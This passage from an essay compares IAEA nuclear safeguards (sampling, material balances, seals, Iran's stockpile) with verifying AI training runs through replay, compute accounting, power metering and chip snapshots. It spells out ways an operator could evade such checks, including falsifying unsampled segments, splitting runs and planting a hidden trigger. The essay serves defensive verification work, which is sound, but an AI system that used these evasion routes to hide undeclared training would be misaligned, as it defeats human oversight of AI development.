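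Real replay errors are also unlikely to be normal and independent. If the inspector's software differs from the operator's, all 228 replays may fail together. A tiny difference can become a large one when training involves a yes-or-no decision. Donaghy and colleagues, for example, had their system skip five steps whenever the size of the gradient exceeded 5. If the original run had calculated 5.0001 and an inexact replay 4.9999, the original would have skipped five steps that the replay carried out.

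### Making replay exact

No instrument can weigh plutonium without error, but a training run can be replayed exactly if both sides agree to carry out every operation in the same order with the same rounding. The replay then gives identical model weights, bit for bit, so the tolerance can be zero and the inspector only has to compare hashes.

Exact replay changes the operator's best strategy. Under a loose tolerance, the operator in the earlier example could spread its falsification over 334 segments and pass all 228 replays. With exact replay, each of those segments fails if it is checked, and the chance that 228 random draws miss all of them is about 0.04%. The simple pass-or-fail formula applies again.

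The cheapest approach is to replay on the same type of chip with the same software. The operator needs deterministic kernels, which are small GPU programs written to give the same result every time. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that this mode adds 20–30% to training time. Replacing only the one nondeterministic operation in a small network added about 1%.

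Results from 2026 show that this works for much larger models. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built deterministic kernels for everything from pretraining to the use of the finished model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as "minimal". DeepSeek wanted the kernels for debugging and consistent behaviour, so developers may adopt such kernels without pressure from auditors.

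Replaying a reinforcement learning run also requires the model to generate the same practice answers, but its output can change slightly depending on which other requests the chip processes at the same time. Kernels that prevent this initially reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and later engineering cut the loss to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The engineers who made that improvement also extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

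**Different types of chip.** An inspector may not have the operator's hardware, and getting results to match exactly across chip types takes more computing time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a library built at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised AI training. RepOps fixes the order of operations on all hardware. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, but it slowed running or training a one-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%.

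Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, then used RepOps for the complete pretraining run of OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 GPUs for about a month. Anyone can replay any of the run's 80,957 steps on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The team had to restart the run several times from earlier checkpoints and compared hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that they matched.

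The run was about five times slower than optimised PyTorch on the same 48 GPUs. That excludes hashing the model's state, which added about 6 seconds to each step, when a typical step took 28 seconds. The team also trained with 8-bit numbers to avoid an even larger slowdown, and the final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a conventional 16-bit version. Shavit doubts that operators would accept an overhead of 20%, so they are very unlikely to accept one of 400%. For large runs, equipping the inspector's trusted cluster with the operator's type of chip looks much cheaper.

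**Recorded rounding.** Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get the same results from different GPUs without forcing them to add in the same order. The operator calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. Results from two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits, so they round to the same value. Occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers. The operator therefore records which way it rounded in these borderline cases, and the inspector rounds the same way.

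With this method, three types of GPU produced identical models with 23 million and 117 million parameters. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's work took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. An operator could lie about the rounding, but that would only let it choose among models that all follow from the declared data and settings.

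Storage is the main obstacle. For the larger model, a version of GPT-2, the records took about 18 megabytes per step even after compression, and each step processed only 512 tokens. The records grow with the number of tokens, so at that rate 400 billion tokens would produce about 14 petabytes, for a model less than a tenth the size of OPEN-1B. Since inspectors use only a tiny fraction of the recorded choices, a better way of predicting which ones matter could greatly reduce the storage needed.

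### After a failed replay

A low reading on a can of plutonium does not by itself prove diversion. The inspector can measure the can again, use a better instrument, check the records with the operator and draw more items from the same stratum. If none of this yields an innocent explanation, the IAEA treats the finding as an anomaly and investigates further. Its model agreement allows for special inspections in addition to routine ones, and its statute allows its Board of Governors to act on possible cases of non-compliance.

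Two independent readings of a correctly declared can would both exceed a limit of three standard deviations about twice in a million cases, but a systematic error affects both readings. This problem is extreme in deterministic replay, where any mistake in the inspector's software will recur exactly. Repeating the replay on the same chips can rule out a momentary hardware fault on the inspector's side, but rerunning the disputed segment on the operator's type of chip, with both sides watching, is more useful. If that run also fails to produce the declared checkpoint, the record is wrong.

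With exact replay, the two sides can also find the first step on which they disagree. They compare hashes halfway through the segment, then repeat the comparison in the half that contains the first difference. For a segment of 1,000 steps, this takes about ten comparisons. Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds with more hashes in each. If two parties disagree about an entire run and compare about 20 checkpoints per round, they recompute less than 6% of it. The two sides then narrow the disputed step down to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. A referee can recompute that operation with about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

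This could help states that do not trust each other's inspectors, because a neutral party with modest equipment could settle the dispute while seeing only a small part of the model. IAEA inspectors have no equivalent, since they cannot trace a missing kilogram back to the moment it left the can.

The search fails if honest runs differ, because it stops at the first harmless rounding difference. Yao and colleagues avoid this for inference by giving every operation its own tolerance and searching for the first operation whose difference exceeds its tolerance. A referee then checks that operation against the theoretical limits on rounding error. If the result is within those limits but still suspicious, several independent parties recompute the operation and vote.

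Even a perfect search finds only the step that cannot be reproduced, not the cause, which could be a false batch of data, a software bug or a faulty chip. The next replays should test these explanations. If a chip was faulty, other steps that used it may fail, and steps that did not use it should pass. If the declared data are false, the step should fail on any hardware.

The auditor cannot dismiss a failed segment just because the neighbouring segments pass. As Xia and colleagues point out, later steps can be computed correctly from weights the operator has already altered. An operator who changed the weights once, to plant a hidden trigger, would leave only one segment that fails.

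The auditor could choose other steps to replay using the loss and the size of the weight change that the operator reported for each step. To test this, Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how unusual these values were and sampled the top group more heavily. That group contained 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the operator had skipped the update. Compared with uniform sampling, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with false learning rates, but increased it by 38% when none of the skipped updates were in the top group. The researchers also set the sample sizes using their knowledge of the planted violations, which a real auditor would not have. Unusual values are thus a reasonable guide for some of the follow-up replays, but the auditor still needs to choose the others at random.

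If a faulty chip caused the difference, the operator can repair the record only by repeating the training from that point. For a large run this could waste weeks of computing, so an agreement might let operators declare a few irreproducible steps as exceptions. The number would have to be very small, because each exception could also hide one deliberate change to the weights.

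## Balancing the whole account, for uranium and for computation

Inspectors sample items to check whether the operator's records are true. But a plant that dissolves, mixes and presses plutonium cannot measure it perfectly, so a loss smaller than the measurement error can occur without any record being false. The IAEA therefore also checks whether the whole account balances.

### The balance equation and the D statistic

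For each accounting period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

The term in brackets is the book inventory, and the closing stock is what the operator measures at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,940 kg and then measures 340 kg. The book inventory is therefore 360 kg, so MUF is 20 kg. A negative MUF means the plant seems to have gained material.

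In a store of sealed cans MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects some MUF because every term in the equation contains measurement error. Whether 20 kg is alarming depends on the standard deviation of MUF. If the errors in the four terms are independent,

σ²(MUF) = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing).

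The IAEA's glossary lists the relative error it expects for each type of plant: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The figure for waste stores is 25%. In the example, 1% of the plutonium that passes through is 80 kg, so a MUF of 20 kg is unremarkable.

The operator calculates MUF from its own figures, and false figures can make it come out at zero. This is where sampling supports the balance. Inspectors compare each sampled item with its declared value, and, as Burr et al. describe, they also test the differences as a group with the D (difference) statistic. If a stratum has *N* items and the inspector measures *n* of them,

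*D* = (*N*/*n*) Σ (operator's value − inspector's value).

If ten cans sampled from the earlier store of 200 average 40 g short, *D* is 8 kg. With a measurement error of 1%, the standard deviation of *D* is about 1.3 kg if the errors are independent and 4 kg if all ten cans share the same error.

For a whole plant, inspectors add up the *D* values with the same signs as in the balance equation, so an overstated closing stock counts as negative. MUF − *D* is then the inspector's own estimate of the balance. Here is what each figure would be, on average, after a loss of 8 kg:

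| State of the records | MUF | *D* | MUF − *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 8 kg | 0 | 8 kg |
| Closing stock overstated by 8 kg | 0 | −8 kg | 8 kg |
| Closing stock overstated by 4 kg | 4 kg | −4 kg | 8 kg |

MUF − *D* detects any mixture of the two, provided that 8 kg is large compared with the statistic's uncertainty. In the first row, though, every can matches its label. An inspector could measure all of them and find no defect, so a larger sample does not help. The loss appears only in the balance, where it has to be distinguished from the measurement error of everything that passed through the plant.

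In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990), James Lovett, a former IAEA official, criticised the agency for neglecting this difference. IAEA procedures focused on finding falsified data at the 8 kg level. Lovett saw little reason to search that finely if the true accounts were much less accurate than 8 kg.

### How much a large plant can lose

Suppose the inspector raises an alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, which happens 5% of the time when nothing is missing. To have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, a loss must push the expected MUF another 1.645 standard deviations above that limit. The smallest such loss is

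3.29 × σ(MUF) = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg,

or about 33 significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than no loss at all. To detect 8 kg with 95% probability, the plant would have to close its balance to within 0.03%.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990 about the large reprocessing plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. His figure was 246 kg, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). The IAEA used the same formula to set a relaxed standard for such plants, which Lovett gives as 250 kg. It seems to have dropped that standard in 1991, but Lyman found no one working on Rokkasho who claimed the plant could meet the 8 kg goal.

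Measurement error may be smaller than the value used in the formula. Lovett thought an error of 0.3% was realistic, which would reduce the detectable loss to about 75 kg. The IAEA had declined to update its standard in the mid-1980s because doing so would penalise operators who measured well. Its 2022 glossary still gives 1% for plutonium reprocessing, a value set in the 1970s.

A discrepancy can last for years, as one did at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg. PNC could measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes, but only to within about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was stuck there, the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity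 with 95% confidence.

The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, and PNC resisted until a campaign group in Washington made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) note in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that this was still at least one significant quantity. The process had also taken more than two years, against an official deadline of one month for this kind of material.

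### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

The main reply to Miller is to balance the account more often. About 154 kg of plutonium passes through the example plant each week. One per cent of that is 1.5 kg, and 3.29 times this is about 5 kg, so a weekly balance could in principle reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. Near-real-time accountancy avoids this by estimating the stock while the plant runs, from the volume and concentration of the liquid in its tanks, but these estimates add their own errors.

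Slow losses are harder. The closing stock of one week is the opening stock of the next, so when inspectors add up a year of weekly balances, all the stocktakings in between cancel:

Σ MUF = first opening stock + all receipts − all shipments − last closing stock.

If the plant's instruments always read 1% too high on receipts, the error still adds up to 80 kg over a year, as it does in the annual balance. Each week's error is ten times the 150 g a week that adds up to 8 kg over a year.

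Statisticians can detect smaller losses by using the order of the results. A constant measurement bias makes cumulative MUF rise in a straight line, and Page's test, which Lovett recommends, checks for a change in the slope. Lovett cites an estimate that this approach could detect 18 kg over one week or 24 kg over a year, even with 1% errors. These amounts are about a tenth of the conventional figure, though the test needs a baseline period in which nothing was missing.

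The method has been less convincing in practice. In 2001 the operator of Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, and its European inspectors described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. A pipe later leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff detected the leak in 2005, before the safety instruments did. The operator then said that the accounts were never meant to follow material in anything like real time. The episode suggests that plants may not carry out the method as described, though it does not refute Lovett's statistics.

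Seals and cameras make it harder to remove material unnoticed, but they don't reduce the error of the balance. Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over the spent fuel pond. Kuperman and colleagues object that many areas have too many pipes, valves and pumps for either to work. Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, accepted the figure of 80 kg for a 1% error and concluded that the IAEA needed additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out during random inspections at short notice.

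### A balance for computing

An auditor of training runs has the same two tasks. Replay tests whether the declarations are true, but a data centre could do all its declared work and also run something undeclared. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, propose to check for this with compute accounting. The inspector subtracts the confirmed work from an estimate of what the chips did, or could have done, and the remainder should be too small for a forbidden run.

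Counting operations starts from a simple product:

operations = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate every customer's utilisation and report it twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors.

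Suppose an operator runs 10,000 NVIDIA A100s, an older type of AI chip, for 100 days. Each chip can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so together they could perform at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ in that time. If the operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, that accounts for 37% of the capacity.

The other 63% need not be suspicious. Chips wait for data, memory and each other, and they repeat work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ operations, the number its training run requires, while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures are correct, but they differ by 5 × 10²⁴, which is half of the European Union's threshold.

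Replay is far more precise than this accounting. In the earlier audit of 10,000 segments, 228 replays had a 90% chance of exposing 100 wholly false ones. In this run, those 100 segments would amount to 10²³ operations. Even in an honest run, the gap between required and performed operations is 50 times as large. Lovett's complaint about plutonium applies here too, since an inspector can search the records for falsifications much smaller than the amount the account leaves unexplained.

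### Why operations are harder to balance than plutonium

Except for what is slowly lost to radioactive decay, all the plutonium that enters a plant is in the product, the waste, the pipes or someone's possession, so inspectors who doubt the balance can have it measured again. PNC eventually settled most of its discrepancy by opening the gloveboxes and recovering the powder. A data centre has no closing stock to remeasure. Later operations overwrite the intermediate results of earlier ones, and nobody can check how busy a chip was last month unless an instrument recorded it at the time.

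An honest operator's MUF should also scatter around zero once the operator has corrected its instruments and allowed for material stuck in the equipment. The unexplained part of a computing account is always positive and usually large, so the inspector has to estimate how much of it is normal. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. About 50% is common for training.

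One proposed method is to count active chip-hours with electricity meters and subtract the hours the declared work would take at high utilisation. In the example, the chips were active for 24 million hours, and the declared run would need 17.8 million at 50% utilisation. An honest operator that reached only 37% could not explain the other 6.2 million hours, in which the chips could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 50%. The inspector could avoid this false alarm by assuming 37%, but an operator that actually reached 50% could then use 6.2 million hours for undeclared work without this method detecting it.

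Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. Their second method estimates the operations performed from physical measurements and limits how much work the operator may repeat. This suits inference, because chips do not normally repeat work there. In training, a ban on repeated work would be expensive. (A third method, recognising workloads by their power use, belongs with undeclared facilities.)

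*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and count operations as they happen. Each processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computing had gone into it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give the total for the finished model without counting anything twice. This total is the closest equivalent in computing to a stock of uranium. It would include all the runs used to train a model, as a limit on total operations requires. The method depends on secure hardware that developers have yet to build and install.

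A data centre can also use a kind of containment that limits the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart would divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Such groups could still run text models for users but could not efficiently share the work of a large training run, however much of the chips' time was unaccounted for. Inspectors could check the cabling with cameras and visits. The limits would hinder permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make them ineffective.

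### What a power meter can add

Every operation uses energy, and an inspector can meter a chip's power supply without trusting the operator's hardware or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tightly such readings limit undeclared work. Over any period,

total energy = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + overhead,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the average energies per operation. The meter gives only the total. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, where the chip stores them and the supply voltage. On an A100 it varied about 25-fold across the combinations tested, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Even with 16-bit numbers alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19.

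The same reading therefore fits many different amounts of work. The most undeclared work that the reading cannot exclude is

*C*₂ ≤ (uncertainty in declared energy + uncertainty in overhead) / lowest possible *r*₂.

Undeclared work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues take the smaller of these two limits, find its worst case over all levels of declared work, and divide by the chip's declared capacity, the most operations it could perform in that period in the declared number format. The result, which they call β, can exceed 1 because an A100 performs 8-bit operations at up to twice the speed of 16-bit ones.

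| What the inspector knows or assumes (each row adds to the one above) | β |
|---|---|
| Power readings, and declared work confirmed to have run in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy of declared work measured by replay, with the chip's operating conditions observed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as two measured examples | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use for the whole period, which narrows the range of its overhead | 0.059 |

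At an ambiguity of 1.16, power readings rule out almost nothing, because they are compatible with more undeclared work than the chip could do if it spent the whole period on declared-format operations. The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that assumes every unknown takes its worst value at once, which may be physically impossible. In an experiment designed to test the method, Kimpson and colleagues showed that the true ambiguity is at least 0.41.

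In the second row, replay has another purpose. The inspector reruns declared work on its own chips to learn how much energy that work should have used. The figure of 0.34 assumes that the inspector's chips match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. This is plausible for identical chips, since four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but a gap of 0.2 picojoules between different makes would raise β to about 0.54. The inspector must also know the clock speed of the operator's chip during the run, because voltage changes with it. No deployable method can yet establish that speed independently. Without it β stays near 1, so for now replay adds little to what the inspector can prove with a power meter.

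The last two rows depend on assumptions about the undeclared work and the state of the chip, which the meter cannot confirm. For the third row, Kimpson and colleagues measured parts of a language model running on real text with 8-bit numbers. These parts used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, compared with 0.51 for the least energy-intensive arithmetic they tested. Dividing by 2.53 instead of 0.51 cuts β by almost four-fifths, but the researchers do not claim that all useful work uses that much energy. The final assumption, that the chip was never cold and idle, is more modest and changes β only slightly.

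These figures come from one type of chip and its built-in energy counter. An external meter would also pick up cooling and power-supply losses, which would widen the uncertainty. However, an antenna beside the rack might be able to read the clock speed, and a trusted direct measurement of the overhead would lower the final figure from 0.059 to 0.030, though Kimpson and colleagues have not tested either method.

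Weekly balances help with plutonium partly because less material passes through the plant in a week than in a year. Shorter periods would not help with computation, at least in this model, which uses only total energy, because each period has the same relative uncertainty and the uncertain amounts add up across periods. Longer observation averages out random noise in the meter but does not reveal how much energy each operation used.

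The size of the facility matters as much here as it does at Rokkasho. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their bound to whole data centres, but multiplying it by capacity gives a rough estimate. For the 10,000 chips in the example, a bound of 0.34 corresponds to 9 × 10²⁴ operations over 100 days, just under the European threshold, and a bound of 0.059 corresponds to 1.6 × 10²⁴. With 100,000 chips, even a bound of 0.059 would allow 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for an entire undeclared run above the threshold.

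## Making sure the sampled list is the real one

The sample sizes so far are correct only if the inspector draws from a complete list, the operator cannot predict the draw, and the items stay unchanged until the inspector has checked them. If one of these conditions fails, the real detection probability can be far lower than the calculated one. In the store of 200 plutonium cans, 88 random measurements give a 90% chance of catching an operator that has emptied four. Suppose the operator knows that inspectors always measure the 40 cans nearest the door and choose only the other 48 at random. It can then empty four of the remaining 160, which lowers the chance of detection to 76%. If it knows all 88 in advance, it can empty four cans that won't be measured, and the chance is zero.

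### How nuclear inspectors protect the list

At a stocktaking, the operator gives the inspectors a list of the items in the store. Before measuring anything, the inspectors count the items and compare the labels with the list. Counting is quick and reveals a listed can that is missing, but it does not show whether a can is full, so the inspectors also measure a sample.

An operator could defeat the count by showing the same can twice. If inspectors count one room in the morning and another in the afternoon, the operator could carry four cans across at lunchtime to fill a gap in the second room. The IAEA uses seals and cameras during a stocktaking to make sure inspectors verify each item only once. An operator can also borrow cans from another plant and return them after the inspection. To prevent this, the IAEA can inspect plants that hold similar material at the same time, or seal the material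 at the first plant until inspectors have finished at the last.

The sampling method also matters. Random sampling gives every item the same chance of selection, while systematic sampling takes items at a fixed interval, such as every fifth item. Either method could select 40 of the 200 cans. With a random draw, the inspector has a 59% chance of finding at least one of four empty cans. But an operator who expects the inspector to check every fifth can could empty cans 1, 6, 11 and 16. Even if the inspector picks the starting can at random, only one of the five possible starts exposes the theft, so the chance of detection is 20%.

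Seals and cameras also protect items between visits. The simplest seals are single-use devices on a loop of wire, with unique markings that inspectors can recognise. Others contain battery-powered electronics that monitor a fibre-optic loop and log every opening. Inspectors have to examine the container and the loop as well as the seal, because someone could cut through the back of a container and leave the seal intact. They can seal a heavy cask of spent fuel to an immovable object so that they don't have to lift the cask to look at the bottom. Where items would be difficult to remeasure, the IAEA normally uses two devices or systems together.

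These measures maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. As long as it holds, inspectors can rely on a measurement they made last year and remeasure less. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the contents again to find out whether anyone has removed material, since seals also break by accident.

### Iran's stocks since June 2025

In Iran, the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge over an entire stockpile. Israel and the United States bombed the country's nuclear sites over 12 days in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to those sites since. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg for the most sensitive material, uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. IAEA guidelines call for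 verifying such material every month. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify it for 17 months.

The IAEA can still say what Iran declared before the strikes, but in February 2026 it reported that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium, according to PBS. By June, Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to its stocks of low or highly enriched uranium (Al-Monitor, 2026). In November, the agency still did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي*, 2026).

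Inspections elsewhere in the country help the IAEA verify the stock at the sites visited, but not the 60% material. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had visited many of the facilities the strikes had not hit. In September 2026 they inspected the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%.

The IAEA has a declaration for one plant that it has been unable to inspect. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

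Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, but that it remains committed to its safeguards obligations. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling".

None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything. But if inspectors return, Iran would have to provide a new inventory before they could sample, because they could not rely on the old list. They would also have to find, count and measure the material again. Some containers may be damaged or buried, and it could be hard to tell uranium under rubble from uranium that someone has taken away. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains one significant quantity. That is less than a tenth of the stock, so an unexplained gap of that size would matter.

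### Fixing the training record before the draw

A training record is easier to protect from changes than a store of plutonium. Once the operator has published hashes of its checkpoints, it cannot change a checkpoint unnoticed. Nguyen and colleagues use a Merkle tree so that the operator needs to publish only one hash. The operator hashes each checkpoint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. To prove later that a checkpoint was in the tree, it supplies the file and one neighbouring hash from each level. With 10,000 checkpoints, this takes at most 14 hashes, or less than half a kilobyte.

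Like a tamper-evident seal, the commitment exposes later changes to a checkpoint, but it does not guarantee that the checkpoint will still exist when the inspector asks for it. The audit therefore has to treat a missing checkpoint as a failure. Otherwise, operators could blame a broken disk whenever the inspector drew a false segment. The operator also has to commit promptly, because the hash cannot reveal changes made before it was computed.

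The inspector draws the segments only after the commitment. Nguyen and colleagues propose using random numbers that do not exist until then, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The operator then cannot know in advance which segments will be checked and falsify only the others.

The storage-saving scheme of Nguyen and colleagues reveals the sample one epoch at a time, but the total number of draws is fixed. If all the draws come early, the operator then knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

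In the earlier example of 10,000 segments and 228 replays, about one run in ten has no draws in the last 100 segments. An operator who decides in advance to falsify those 100 faces the intended 90% chance of detection. But an operator who commits to 100 segments at a time and watches the draws can stay honest until a run in which it sees that none of the last 100 will be replayed, then falsify them with no risk of detection by replay.

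Drawing the whole sample after the run would solve this, but the operator would have to store every checkpoint, and the inspector might detect a violation too late. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding on each segment independently, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. In the example, each segment would have a 2.28% chance of selection. The number of replays would then vary, usually between about 200 and 260. The chance of missing 100 false segments would be

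(1 − 0.0228)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%,

which is the expression that the IAEA's formula uses as an upper limit.

Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that their protocol never checks whether the segments form a single run that produced the submitted model. An operator could commit to the segments of one run and submit a model from another, and every replay would pass. To prevent this, the inspector has to check that each segment starts with the previous segment's final weights, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. The inspector can do this for all 10,000 segments by comparing hashes, without replaying any. The comparison should include the optimizer state, because an operator could otherwise alter it between two segments and change the training steps that follow.

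The inspector must also be able to verify where the chain begins. An operator could report one long run as several shorter ones, each starting where the last one ended. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations might then appear as ten runs, each below the European threshold. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights that a known procedure generates from a short seed, so that the inspector can reproduce them. A run that continues from an existing model would need a different rule, such as requiring its starting weights to match the last checkpoint in that model's record.

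### Why a consistent record is not enough

A can of plutonium holds the material that the inspector wants to account for, so if the operator has taken 2 kg, a sufficiently good measurement will show it. A training record, however, is only the operator's report of what its chips did. The record of the declared model can be perfect even if the operator used some of the chips to train a secret one.

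Suppose an operator declares a 100-day run on 10,000 chips. It might have finished the work in 50 days and spent the other 50 training something else. Or it might have trained the declared model elsewhere in advance, then released the commitments on schedule while the declared chips did other work. All 228 replays would pass in both cases. Even an exact replay of every segment would prove only that the declared data and settings lead to the declared weights, not that the declared chips did this work and nothing else.

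Replay can also miss false testimony. Nguyen and colleagues note that forged logs have passed early versions of the replay test.

### Snapshots from the chips

In 2023, Shavit proposed collecting evidence from the chips themselves. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) would briefly freeze the chip and take a snapshot of the weights in its memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each snapshot would contain only part of the weights. The operator would store the snapshot. The firmware would keep a hash of it in memory that only the firmware can write to, or send a signed hash to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who could predict it would load false weights just beforehand.

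The inspector then draws a random sample of the operator's chips and examines them at the data centre or at a neutral site. Each inspection has three parts:

- checking the serial number, which shows that this is the chip the inspector selected and that the operator has not secretly sold it;
- reading the hashes of its snapshots;
- looking for signs that someone has tampered with the chip or its firmware.

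For every hash, the operator has to produce the snapshot and a training record that leads to it. The inspector can test the record by replaying segments. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones by chance. An operator with no valid record for a snapshot has failed to explain what that chip was doing.

A dishonest operator might try to invent data that would produce the logged weights. To make this harder, Shavit suggests that the operator commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot know which weights the chips will record. This does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run.

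### How many chips to inspect

Shavit calculates how many chips, *s*, an inspector must sample in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*))(1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × (*T*ₘ/*T*).

The terms are:

- *p*, the required detection probability;
- *H*, the size of the run to be caught, in operations;
- *a*, the number of operations that one chip can perform in a day;
- *T*, the length of the run in days;
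- *C*, the number of chips the operator owns;
- *f*, the average number of snapshots per chip per day;
- *T*ₘ, the length of the monitoring period in days.

A run of *H* operations in *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, so a random draw selects one of them with probability *H*/(*aTC*). The chance that this chip logged at least one snapshot during the monitoring period is 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that one draw finds evidence. The logarithms give the number of draws needed to reach *p*, and the last factor divides these draws among the monitoring periods in the run.

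For example, an operator with 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 3,820 of them, or 3.8%, to complete a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If chips log a snapshot every ten days on average, each has a 95% chance of logging at least one in 30 days, so each randomly sampled chip has a 3.6% chance of containing evidence of the run. For a 90% chance of detection, the inspector must sample 63 chips every 30 days, or about 760 a year.

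Shavit gives yearly figures for several past and projected runs under the same assumptions:

| Training run | Operations | Inspections a year with 100,000 chips | With 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |
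| Projected model, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | too few chips for the run | 58 |

The table seems to rely on an approximation that overstates the sample when a run needs a large share of the chips. For the trillion-parameter model, the equation gives about 45 inspections instead of 60. For smaller shares, the figures for inspections a year are about 2.4 times the number of such runs that all the chips together could complete in a year. The IAEA's sample size for many small items has the same form, a constant times the total content divided by the goal amount. The computing power of the individual chips doesn't affect the result, just as the size of the cans didn't.

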